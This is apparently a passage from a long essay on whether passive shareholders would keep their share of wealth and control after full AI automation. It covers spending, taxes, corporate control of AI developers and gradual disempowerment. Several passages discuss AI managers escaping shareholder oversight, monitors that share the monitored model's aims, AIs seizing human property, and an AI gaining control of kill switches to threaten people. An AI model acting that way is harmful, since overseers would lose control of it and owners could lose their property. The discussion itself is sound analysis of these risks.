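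If Ruth instead spends a fixed $40,000 a year, fast growth helps her keep up with Sam. At a 5% return, she needs $800,000 to pay for that spending forever, so only the other $200,000 of her original $1 million grows as fast as Sam's money, and she ends up with about a fifth of his wealth. At a 30% return, she needs only $133,000 and ends up with about 87% of his wealth.

The average owner spends too, about 2.5% of wealth a year in the earlier illustration of dilution. A retiree who spends 4% a year would then lose half his share in 46 years from spending alone. If an owner spent nothing, his share would grow by 2.5% a year, which should more than cover what an index holder usually loses to fees, private companies and new firms.

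### Profits that a firm keeps

Whatever an AI-run firm saves belongs to its shareholders, so even a firm that reinvests all its earnings does not accumulate wealth separately from its human owners.

Suppose a firm worth $1,000 million earns $100 million in a year, and an index holder owns 1% of it. If the firm spends the profit on data centres worth $100 million, it is then worth $1,100 million and his 1% is worth $11 million. The firm has saved $1 million for him without his doing anything. If it pays out the profit instead, he receives $1 million in cash. If he spends that cash while the other owners use their $99 million to buy new shares, his shares are still worth $10 million, but the firm is now worth $1,099 million and he owns only 0.91% of it.

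Slow owners do best with firms that pay small dividends, because inertia then makes them save the profits. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, has paid no dividend since 1967, so its shareholders have had to sell shares to spend any of its profits. The example assumes that a dollar kept inside the firm adds a dollar to the value of its shares. That would not hold if managers wasted the money or never let shareholders have it.

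### Family fortunes

In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015) argue that heirs to old family fortunes, who needn't work, typically halve their wealth relative to output per person every 20 years or less. Of the 297 families on the first Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans in 1982, only 69 were still on the list in 2014.

| | Growth, 1982–2014 |
|---|---|
| S&P 500, dividends reinvested | 40-fold |
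| 60% stocks and 40% bonds | 28-fold |
| S&P 500, dividends spent | 18-fold |
| The 69 surviving families | 13-fold |
| All 297 families (estimate) | 6-fold |
| US output per person | about 4-fold |

Unlike the three portfolios, the families paid tax. On average they fell behind the mixed portfolio by about 5 percentage points a year, enough to halve their wealth relative to it every 15 years.

Spending is only one of ten causes that Arnott and colleagues list, along with taxes, charity, legal battles, bad investments and division among heirs. It can't have been the only cause, because an owner who spent every dividend from an S&P 500 portfolio would still have beaten the surviving families before tax. Many of the families presumably held too much of one company or too little in shares.

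The last two rows of the table also fit poorly with the article's headline claim of halving every 20 years. The families grew richer faster than the average American, at least during a long boom in stocks and bonds. The halving claim comes mainly from older lists. The ten richest families of 1918, for instance, lost about 5.3% a year relative to output per person until they disappeared from later lists. But many people on a list of the richest are near their peak wealth, so some would have slipped even if they had spent nothing. The method also counts only relatives who are still rich enough to make the list. Arnott and colleagues calculate that the Rockefellers lost 97% of their relative wealth between 1918 and 2014, but they compare John D. Rockefeller's whole fortune with that of one grandson, leaving out hundreds of other heirs.

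Newer research finds that fortunes have become more durable. *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400* (Fernholz and Hagler, 2024) traced inheritances within each family and found that the correlation between families' ranks five years apart rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010, although part of the change may reflect better reporting by Forbes. *The enduring importance of family wealth* (Korom, Lutter and Beckert, 2017) found that heirs were more likely than self-made entrepreneurs to stay on the list.

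Old families also lose their places because other people get rich. Zheng (2021) found that newcomers accounted for about half of the rise in top wealth shares over short periods and more than 80% over longer ones. This effect is part of n in the share equation, and heirs could not have prevented it by spending less.

Cornelius Vanderbilt, a railway and shipping tycoon, was the richest man in the world when he died in 1877, and he left his eldest son about $100 million. Within 70 years the family had lost most of it. In *The Missing Billionaires*, Haghani and White (2023) calculate that if the heirs had held a diversified portfolio of American companies, paid their taxes and spent 2% of their wealth a year, each living descendant would have more than $5 billion.

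They make a similar calculation for the roughly 4,000 American millionaires of 1900. According to Goodkind, who reported on their work for CNN, a family with $5 million that invested in the whole stock market and spent 2% a year would have had $16 billion by 2023. If a quarter of the 4,000 had done this, their heirs would form about 16,000 billionaire households. Forbes counted about 730 American billionaires, hardly any of whom had inherited an old fortune.

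These hypothetical families would have increased their share of American wealth. Their wealth would have grown by a factor of 3,200 between 1900 and 2023, while American wealth as a whole grew by a factor of very roughly 1,700. The comparison is a little too favorable, because it assumes they invested only in stocks, and in a country whose stock market turned out to be one of the century's best. Still, it suggests that an owner who made almost no decisions could have gained share for more than a century by spending little.

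### A foundation, a state and two cities

Institutions can bind themselves to spend slowly, which few families manage. The rule they choose matters a great deal.

American private foundations must spend about 5% of their assets each year, though they have ways around this, such as giving the money to charitable accounts that have no minimum. Trammell and Patel argue that the rule would be close to meaningless after full automation, since returns would probably be many times higher than 5%. At such returns, the rule wouldn't stop a foundation from growing, but it would still reduce its share of wealth as much as it does now. Compared with a trust that spent nothing, a foundation spending 5% would lose half its relative wealth every 14 years at any rate of return.

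Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil income abroad, mostly follows indexes and was worth about $2 trillion in 2025. Since 2001 the government has aimed to spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. It first estimated that return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017.

The rule protects the fund's purchasing power, but not its share of the world's wealth. If the fund earns 3% after inflation and the government spends 3%, the fund stays the same size while the world's wealth grows. So far, new oil money has offset this. The fund's holding rose from about 1.3% of the world's listed shares in 2014 to about 1.5% a decade later, partly because it also moved money from bonds into shares. If AI raised expected returns to 30% and Norway raised its spending to match, the fund would be in Ruth's position, halving every 2.3 years relative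 to an owner who spent nothing. If the government left the limit at 3%, the fund would halve every 23 years by the same measure.

Benjamin Franklin's experiment lasted much longer. When he died in 1790, he left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each (then about $4,400). The cities were to lend the money to young tradesmen at 5% interest for a century, then spend about three quarters of the total on public works and lend the rest for another hundred years. Franklin expected each fund to exceed £4 million by the end.

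Boston's fund had grown roughly 90-fold by the early 1890s, about as much as the American economy, while Philadelphia's had grown only about 20-fold. Boston then spent most of its money, as Franklin had wished. The rest grew about 50-fold over the next century, but the economy grew almost 400-fold. In 1990 Boston's fund had nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million.

Spending explains only part of this shortfall, because even a fund that never spends can lose share if it owns too little of what is growing. In its second century, Boston's fund fell far behind the economy even though it was mostly reinvesting. Factories had replaced the workshops whose apprentices Franklin wanted to help, so the fund had few suitable borrowers, and its managers kept much of the money in safe, interest-paying investments.

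### Spending once or spending every year

Christiano thinks strategy-stealing could also fail, lastly, because humans care about things besides the long-run future. In his example of humans with 99% of all resources and an unaligned AI with 1%, suppose the humans devote only a tenth of theirs to the future and the AI devotes everything. Humans then contribute 9.9% of all resources and the AI contributes 1%, so humans provide about 91% of the resources aimed at the future instead of 99%. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage for the AI that doesn't change the basic argument. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could waste much of the future's value, if people would have wanted to give the future more weight after thinking harder.

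Trammell and Patel expect the effects of unequal saving to compound. Today someone who squanders an inheritance can go back to work, and his children can earn their own fortunes. After full automation, they argue, neither he nor his heirs could ever catch up with people who had kept their capital. Today, when the rich accumulate capital, returns also tend to fall and wages to rise, because machines need workers. If machines no longer need workers, savers can keep accumulating without lowering returns or raising wages.

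The two views differ mainly in what they assume about repeated spending. Christiano's conclusion holds if humans set aside a tenth of their wealth once and reinvest everything it earns. They can consume the other nine tenths as they please, because the reserved tenth grows as fast as the AI's wealth. Now suppose humans keep all their wealth in one pot and spend nine tenths of its *income* every year. At a 5% return they spend 4.5% of their wealth annually, and the AI spends nothing:

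| Years | A tenth set aside once: human share of wealth for the future | Nine tenths of income spent every year: human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 99% |
| 50 | 91% | 91% |
| 100 | 91% | 52% |
| 200 | 91% | 1% |

At a 30% return, humans in the last column would fall below half after only 17 years.

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrated Christiano's assumption about strategy-stealing by imagining someone who wants to create as much happiness as possible competing with an AI that wants to make paperclips. Both gather resources in exactly the same way and behave differently only at the end, when they use what they have. Neither falls behind, because neither consumes anything along the way. People, however, use up some of their resources as they go, because they eat, retire and buy presents for their grandchildren.

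Human spending might still come closer to Christiano's case than to a fixed share of income. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that richer people save more of their income, and someone whose wealth grows a thousandfold may struggle to spend a thousand times as much. If everything humans ever want to consume costs a tenth of their wealth, counted in today's money, they lose only that tenth. But wants may grow along with wealth, and rich families have historically found ways to spend a lot.

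A person could also make the reserved tenth harder to spend. Trammell and Patel expect more people to use trusts that pay their descendants a little at a time, and note that AIs may be much better than humans at committing to a plan. An AI trustee could protect an heir's share by refusing his requests for a larger allowance.

### Equally good advisers

If everyone had an equally good AI adviser, everyone might earn the same return. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses this possibility in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), a reply to an essay which argued that equal returns would freeze everyone's share of wealth once AI did all the work.

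One of Alexander's reasons for doubt shows that equal advice isn't enough. Suppose everyone has the same adviser and receives a basic income of $50,000, and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all has only the next $50,000. A good adviser might have warned the neighbour, but one that does what its client asks will let him spend.

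The same arithmetic could create a wealth gap between generations. The wealth of people alive before the boom would have compounded for centuries, and Alexander suggests that they might be "as gods" compared with people born later who have only their basic income.

Alexander also considers how inheritance divides fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. He adds that artificial wombs and robot nannies could let someone have thousands of children. Dividing a fortune makes each heir poorer but doesn't shrink the family's share, since the grandchildren together still own everything their grandfather did. A child can also inherit from two rich parents. Alexander doubts that large families would do much to reduce inequality, because some of the rich would choose to have few children.

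### Taxes on capital

Uneven taxes work like uneven spending, but even a flat tax can change an owner's share if the government passes the money to someone who keeps it. A flat wealth tax paid out equally to every household would help many index holders. The average American household had about $1.06 million in wealth in 2022, while the median was $193,000. A 2% tax would therefore raise about $21,200 per household. A household with $500,000 in an index fund would pay $10,000 and receive $21,200. If it invested the difference, its share of all household wealth would rise by about 2% in the first year.

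Taxes on investment income take a larger share of an owner's wealth as returns rise. A 20% tax takes 1% of wealth each year at a 5% return, and 6% at a 30% return. A taxed owner's wealth would fall by half relative to that of an untaxed owner, such as a foreign state fund with an exemption, in 69 years at the 5% return and 12 years at the 30% return.

A tax on the fastest savers would protect slower savers. A yearly tax of 3% on Sam's wealth, with no tax on Ruth's, would keep the ratio between them constant. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital for this reason, and consider it essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They think a tax on consumption would be less reliable, because the rich could delay their spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate. Ruth would also pay a consumption tax every year, while Sam would pay nothing.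 In *Dos Capital* (2026), a critical reply, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a consumption tax would miss AIs, because they don't consume in the ordinary sense.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that taxing capital hurts workers as long as the economy still needs them. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax, and a government takes a fifth of their returns. They will then invest only in projects that return at least 5%, so workers end up with less equipment, produce less and earn lower wages. Albrecht thinks human work could keep some value for a long time, so this harm would matter during the transition to full automation even if it disappeared once the transition was complete.

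A government could also tax large inheritances. Trammell and Patel say this should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. *Dos Capital* answers that in a world this advanced, the very rich might not die.

Owners can avoid any of these taxes if they can move their capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and he puts all new investment into the other. At a 5% return, he has twice as much in the low-tax country after about eight years. At 30%, it takes about a year and a half. Trammell and Patel conclude that a capital tax would need strong international coordination, which would get harder to achieve as growth sped up. A government can still tax its residents on what they own abroad if foreign banks report it. The United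 States persuaded Swiss banks to do so by threatening them with a 30% tax on payments. An ordinary index holder is easy to tax this way because his fund company already reports his dividends.

Alexander thinks voters would quite likely impose heavy taxes on "immortal unemployed plutocrats". But benefits for people who own little can lead them to save less. A study summarized by Jotwell, a law review site, attributes nearly half of the rise in American wealth concentration over the past fifty years to changes in taxes and benefits, and finds that Social Security and Medicare seem to have reduced saving among the bottom 90%. People who can count on a pension have less reason to build up capital, so they own a smaller share of the country's wealth, though they may be just as secure.

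Governments could regulate spending directly. Trammell and Patel suggest extending something like the minimum spending rate for foundations to very rich individuals, so that nobody could gain share indefinitely by consuming nothing. *Dos Capital* warns that this could force people to waste enormous resources, and that officials would struggle to say what counts as spending. Trammell and Patel also raise the possibility of a maximum spending rate, to stop poorer people from using up assets that they and their heirs would need forever.

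A ban on selling the assets would have a similar effect. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) criticizes a scenario in which people receive claims on distant galaxies and some sell theirs to the rich. The post argues that lawmakers needn't make such claims tradable. An owner who can't sell his claim can't squander it, but he also can't exchange part of it for a share of everyone else's, so he would do as well as the average only if his own galaxy did.

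## Whether shareholders keep control and legal title

An owner can keep a constant share of the world's wealth and still have no say in what companies do with it. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is about influence over the future, while an index fund mainly provides income. Income brings some influence, because the investor can spend it on anything for sale, but someone who receives 1% of every company's profits can't stop any of them from building a weapon.

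Losing control can also cause shareholders to lose the income. The last term in the share equation, d, is what an owner loses when somebody seizes or diverts his wealth. Shareholders' votes and lawsuits help keep d small.

### What shareholders can make a company do

A share normally gives its owner a vote, dividends and a claim on what is left after debts, but the owner can't withdraw part of the company's property. The directors decide whether to pay a dividend, and courts rarely overrule them. A famous exception began in 1916, when Henry Ford stopped his company's special dividends although it had plenty of cash. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued, and in 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court made it pay out about $19 million.

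Shareholders' main power is to elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Shareholders also vote on mergers, and they can sue directors who enrich themselves at the company's expense. An index investor does none of this himself, because the fund is the shareholder and he owns only a part of the fund.

### How insiders take value

Someone who controls a company can have it sell a building to his own firm for half its value, pay his own firm too much for advice, or sell him new shares for less than they are worth. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has 10 million shares, and an index holder owns 1% of them. The controller has the company issue 10 million new shares to himself at $2 each, when they are worth $10. The company is now worth $120 million, including the $20 million he paid, so each of its 20 million shares is worth $6. The value of the index holder's 100,000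 shares has fallen from $1 million to $600,000.

A shareholder can control a company without owning most of it. Some companies have a dual-class structure, in which one class of shares carries more votes per share than another. If a company has 10 million shares with one vote each and 2 million with ten votes each, whoever owns the 2 million has a sixth of the company and two thirds of the votes.

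Conrad Black had this kind of control over Hollinger International, the newspaper group that owned the *Chicago Sun-Times* and London's *Daily Telegraph*. His holding company had about 30% of the shares and 73% of the votes. When Hollinger sold newspapers, the buyers paid extra for a promise that it wouldn't compete with them, and some of this money went to Black and his associates personally. Richard Breeden, a former head of the SEC, led an investigation for the company. He concluded in 2004 that Black and his associates had taken more than $400 million, about 95% of Hollinger's adjusted net income from 1997 to 2003. Black disputed this. A jury convicted him in 2007 over a much smaller sum, an appeals court overturned part of the verdict, and President Trump pardoned him in 2019.

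Such cases vary in how much they cost outsiders. In *Private Benefits of Control* (2004), Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales estimated the value of control by comparing what buyers paid for controlling stakes with the market price of the same companies' shares. Across 39 countries, control was worth an average of 14% of the company's equity. The figure was about 1% in the United States and 65% in Brazil.

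Steady diversion reduces an index holder's share of wealth only once. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and investors demand a 10% return, so its shares are worth $1 billion. If the controller starts diverting 14% of the profits, the shares fall to $860 million, and a 1% stake falls from $10 million to $8.6 million. After that, the index holder again earns 10% a year on the smaller sum. He loses more only if the controller takes more than investors expected. If AI helped insiders raise their take from 1% of profits to 50%, he would lose about half his wealth.

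Investors have increasingly accepted weak voting rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, notes that Alphabet's founders used their extra votes to fund decade-long bets that succeeded, but that such votes have often protected failing managers at other companies.

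### Who casts an index fund's votes

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage most of the money in American index funds. Bebchuk and Hirst (2022), in *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters*, estimated that at the end of 2021 the three managers together held 21.9% of the typical S&P 500 company and cast 24.9% of the votes at its annual meeting. These figures include the managers' active funds.

The legal scholars had earlier examined how much work went into those votes. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, assumed that each member of the teams overseeing companies cost $300,000 a year:

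| | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overseeing companies | 45 | 21 | 12 |
| Companies owned worldwide | about 11,200 | about 13,200 | about 12,200 |
| Estimated yearly cost | $13.5 million | $6.3 million | $3.6 million |
| Cost as a share of fees | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| Staff days per $1 billion invested in a US company | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Companies with which they had no private talks (yearly average, 2017–2019) | 89% | 94% | 95% |

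More recently, BlackRock has reported about 2,300 such conversations with 1,800 companies. If it still holds shares in about 11,000 companies, it had no such conversations with roughly five out of six of them.

Bebchuk and Hirst blame weak oversight on index fund managers' incentives. If better oversight raises the value of a $1 billion stake by 0.1%, the fund's investors gain $1 million, but a manager who charges 0.03% collects only $300 more a year. The improvement doesn't attract customers either, because every rival fund that tracks the same index gains just as much without spending anything. Managers also have reasons to defer to executives, who choose the firms that run their employees' pension plans and who might lobby for laws against powerful index funds.

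Jill Fisch and other legal scholars reply that a small team can study a question once and apply the answer to thousands of companies. Bebchuk and Hirst accept this for general rules, but argue that some tasks, such as judging a company's pay plan, require studying that company.

Index holders also benefit from oversight that other people pay for. If a hedge fund buys 5% of a badly run company and gets its chief executive replaced, every shareholder gains, but only the hedge fund bears the cost. The fund may still need the index managers' votes to win. Like other investors' research, this oversight doesn't change an index holder's share of wealth. Bad management reduces that share only if somebody else gets the money, such as an overpaid executive.

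The effect on influence is harder to dismiss, because most fund investors never choose how fund managers vote their shares. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026), the ten largest American fund managers, including the big three, supported company management more often than the next forty.

Vanguard now lets some customers choose among several voting policies. ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Adds $1.4T S&P Funds to Investor Proxy Program* (2025) reports that just over 80,000 did so in 2025. Vanguard has about 50 million customers, although most of them didn't own a fund in the programme then. Vanguard planned to add its S&P 500 fund to the programme in 2026. A customer who picks a policy still doesn't vote on individual companies, and someone who owns slow capital is unlikely to pick one.

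### When the managers are AIs

Millidge, who argued that owners would lose wealth to newcomers, also expects them to lose control of what they still own. Managers concentrate on one company and see how it works from the inside, while an index investor holds small stakes in thousands. He argues that ownership usually protects investors only from the worst abuses. AI managers would work faster, know more and perhaps coordinate with one another. Humans could therefore lose practical control of the economy long before they stopped owning most of it.

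Someone commenting on a related paper pointed out that shareholders already know little about what their companies are doing, yet the companies mostly serve them well. This is partly because executives own shares and don't want to go to prison. An AI that owns nothing gains nothing from a higher share price, and nobody can jail it. On the other hand, it may not want to enrich itself, and a company's directors could check on it in ways that would be impossible with a person, by keeping a complete record of its work and giving copies of it staged opportunities to steal. They could also replace it overnight.

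Outside shareholders could use AI too. Bebchuk and Hirst say that evaluating a company properly means reading at least several hundred pages a year, so a few days of staff time achieve little. If an AI could do the review for $50, even a manager who stood to gain only $300 would have reason to buy it. Early versions already exist. UAO Research (2026) reports that JPMorgan has replaced outside advisers' voting recommendations with its own AI-assisted system.

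But a monitor can evaluate only the information it can access. The AI manager would write most of what the company publishes, and shareholders have limited rights to inspect anything else. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, narrowed those rights in 2025. The monitor also has to act in the interests of the shareholders. If it is a copy of the model that runs the company, it may share that model's aims or overlook the same mistakes.

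Even a loyal monitor with full access would need someone able to act on what it found. Cheap monitoring would therefore help most in companies where ordinary shareholders can replace the board, which they can't do at most of the leading AI developers.

### Who controls the leading AI developers

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its IPO, its seven founders jointly control a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The trust is meant to help balance investors' interests against the public's. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider people affected by its conduct as well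 as shareholders' financial interests.

According to the filing, Class A holders' votes generally won't change the result of any decision. Lichtenberg describes an exception in which most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, and their share of the vote then follows the split among Class A holders. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, but the founders could give nearly all of these away without losing control. Amazon and Google own mainly Class N shares, which normally have no votes. An index investor who owns part of Anthropic through those two companies therefore gets a claim on its profits and practically no influence.

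Control of the other leading American developers is concentrated too:

| Company | Who has the decisive votes | What ordinary shareholders have |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders on most matters; the trust for most board seats | At most 49.9% of the votes on most matters |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes | One vote a share, or none, depending on the class |
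| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | One vote a share, against ten for each of his |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, through supervoting shares | Shares with fewer votes |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | The company has not listed yet |

OpenAI's entry reflects its October 2025 restructuring. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company filed its IPO plans confidentially, so outsiders don't yet know what rights it will offer the public.

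Concentrated control isn't necessarily worse for humanity than a vote of all shareholders. Index managers would probably have sided with management anyway, and Anthropic's trustees have an explicit duty that fund managers don't. But a person who owns 1% of each of these companies has almost no influence over how they build AI.

### Proving ownership

The forum post *Keeping capital is the challenge* warned that owners might become unable to prove that they own their shares. Most American investors' names don't appear on any company's list of shareholders. That list usually names Cede & Co., which holds shares for a central depository. The depository keeps accounts for banks and brokers, which keep accounts for investors. An index fund adds another intermediary between the investor and the company.

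The records usually match, but not always. After the chairman of Dole Food bought out its other shareholders in 2013, a lawsuit won them extra money for 36.8 million shares, but people submitted apparently valid claims for 49.2 million. One reason was short selling, in which a trader borrows a share and sells it, so the same share can appear in two people's records. The judge sent the money through the depository and left the banks and brokers to work out who should receive it. That worked because everyone accepted the court's authority and the depository's records.

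### Markets that disappeared

Good records don't help if the state stops recognizing them. The Bolsheviks took over Russia's banks in 1917 and its large companies in 1918, and shareholders lost everything. Investors in China lost practically everything after the Communists won in 1949, although the government paid some Chinese business owners a little interest until 1966.

According to the financial historians Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, Russia made up about 6% of the world's stock market in 1900. A Russian with all his money in Russian companies was ruined, but someone who held every country's shares in proportion to the size of its market would have lost about 6%. Spread over a century, that is 0.06% a year, within the range that an index holder now loses to fees and trading.

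Many other markets closed for a time. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (1999), by Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann, covers 39 countries. Of 24 markets they could trace back to 1931, only seven had operated without interruption. Share prices in the United States rose by 4.3% a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%.

Records that cover only markets with a long unbroken history therefore overstate the passive holder's returns. Suppose ten countries have equally large stock markets. Over a century, nine grow tenfold and the tenth falls to zero. An investor who owned all ten would have nine times his original wealth, but a historian who studied only the survivors would report ten times. The difference in yearly returns is just 0.1 percentage points. The survivors' average is thus a fairly good estimate of the global investor's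 return, but it leaves out investors who held only the tenth market and lost everything. Jorion and Goetzmann similarly found that their global index, weighted by the size of each economy, rose nearly as fast as the American market, partly because the United States made up so much of it.

An index fund can also lose its investment without losing legal title. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, foreign funds still owned their Russian shares but couldn't sell them or freely collect the dividends. The index company MSCI removed Russian shares from its indexes at a price of effectively zero. Shortly before the war, they had made up about 3% of its emerging markets index.

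Global investors could bear these losses because they happened in one country at a time. A fund that owns companies in fifty countries depends on fifty governments, which are unlikely to all turn against shareholders in the same decade for unrelated reasons. If AI systems took over courts, police forces and share registries everywhere at about the same time, the risks in different countries would have a common cause, and owning shares in many countries would give much less protection.

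### Would an AI economy respect human property?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. A state that taxes workers has to keep them reasonably healthy and content. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, the state would have less reason to protect its citizens and their property.

People might lose economic power in two ways. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer, but AIs make more and more of the decisions, and most of the economy ends up pursuing aims that no human chose. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and some humans can't afford to live. An index holder who kept his share of wealth would be fairly safe from absolute disempowerment, because he could still afford the same fraction of the world's land, but he could still suffer relative disempowerment.

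David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, doubts that idle owners would keep even their wealth. In an August 2025 interview posted by Wilbin, he imagined a family living on an acre of land in a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. Other people or AIs might see the family as selfish, because the same resources could support millions of digital minds. He conceded that keeping humans alive would be cheap and that they might collect a small rent forever. He claimed only that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

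Duvenaud compares these owners to kings who kept their titles and lost their power. The Crown Estate, land and buildings worth billions of pounds, still legally belongs to the British monarch, who can't sell it. Its profits have gone to the Treasury since 1760, when George III gave them up in return for a fixed income. In the online debate about the paper, a critic objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. By that reading, the history supports fears of a violent takeover more than fears of a gradual one.

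In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that aligned AI, human wealth and formal power would together protect owners. He disputes that AIs would keep wages of their own. He also finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies could lose power if they had truthful AI advisers, because the advisers would warn them of the danger and there are few enough leaders that they could agree on a response. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among humans.

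Davidson's critics replied that an AI working for a ministry might serve the ministry rather than the minister nominally in charge. They also suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power in return for letting AIs take over afterwards. Davidson answered that if AIs put an institution's interests above its leaders', the leaders would probably notice and change the AIs' goals.

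Davidson's argument is more convincing about humanity than about index holders. He expects a few dozen politicians and executives to remain in power. They might let everyone else keep their property, and many rich countries have protected small savers for generations. But index holders would be relying on the goodwill of those few dozen people, or on a legal system whose AI staff those people controlled.

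In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi proposes giving AIs property rights. He argues that AIs might then respect human property out of self-interest, because they would want their own property to be secure and because seizing what humans own could disrupt the capital markets they used themselves. Unlike an earlier proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, his doesn't assume that AIs would want to hire humans.

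However, governments have seized one group's property without frightening everyone else. During the First World War, the United States confiscated the American business of Bayer, a German drug company, and auctioned it in 1918. American investors had little reason to think they would be next. AIs could likewise take property from humans without frightening other owners if every owner could easily tell which group was at risk. Assadi's argument would be stronger if humans and AIs owned shares through the same funds and companies, because then nobody could take one group's wealth without damaging the other's.

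### Cash, state funds and personal shares

The risk of losing control matters for plans to support people whom AI puts out of work. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital. Each also has an obvious weak point:

| Proposal | What citizens control | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income: the state pays everyone cash | They elect the government that taxes and regulates companies | The government stops paying, or companies move abroad |
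| State fund: the state owns shares and distributes the dividends | They elect the government, which also votes as a shareholder wherever a company moves | The government keeps the dividends |
| Universal basic capital: each citizen owns shares | They vote and collect dividends themselves | Insiders divert profits, or courts stop enforcing shareholders' rights |
| Personal capital with "kill switches" | They can also shut down or destroy the equipment they own | Someone disables the switches |

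Government cash payments are riskier than they look if governments have been generous only because they needed workers. Democracy and welfare states developed in industrial economies, where workers could strike. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already pays large sums to people whose work the economy doesn't value highly, especially the old, and these payments could continue indefinitely.

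They also ask why the state should hand out capital when people could buy shares with their cash. One reason is that many people would save too little. Another is that spreading control widely protects everyone, including people who own nothing, from a few very rich owners with armies of drones. A state fund might also be able to invest in private companies that turn small investors away, and so reduce the coverage gap.

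Personal shares rank above a state fund because citizens receive their dividends without going through an official. But if citizens held the shares through an index fund, its manager would normally vote them, and even if citizens voted themselves, millions of small owners would struggle to coordinate. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a democratic state fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control. Norway's fund, for instance, casts its own votes at thousands of companies. But at Anthropic or Meta, no outside shareholder, however large or well organized, can outvote the founders.

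Kill switches are the only proposal whose threat would be effective without a court or a government. Citizens could switch off machines, much as workers now go on strike. Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly as an illustration and warn that it could be very dangerous if done badly. Kill switches would give people the power to threaten destruction, which Finnveden raised as an objection to strategy-stealing. An AI that gained control of enough switches could make the same threat.
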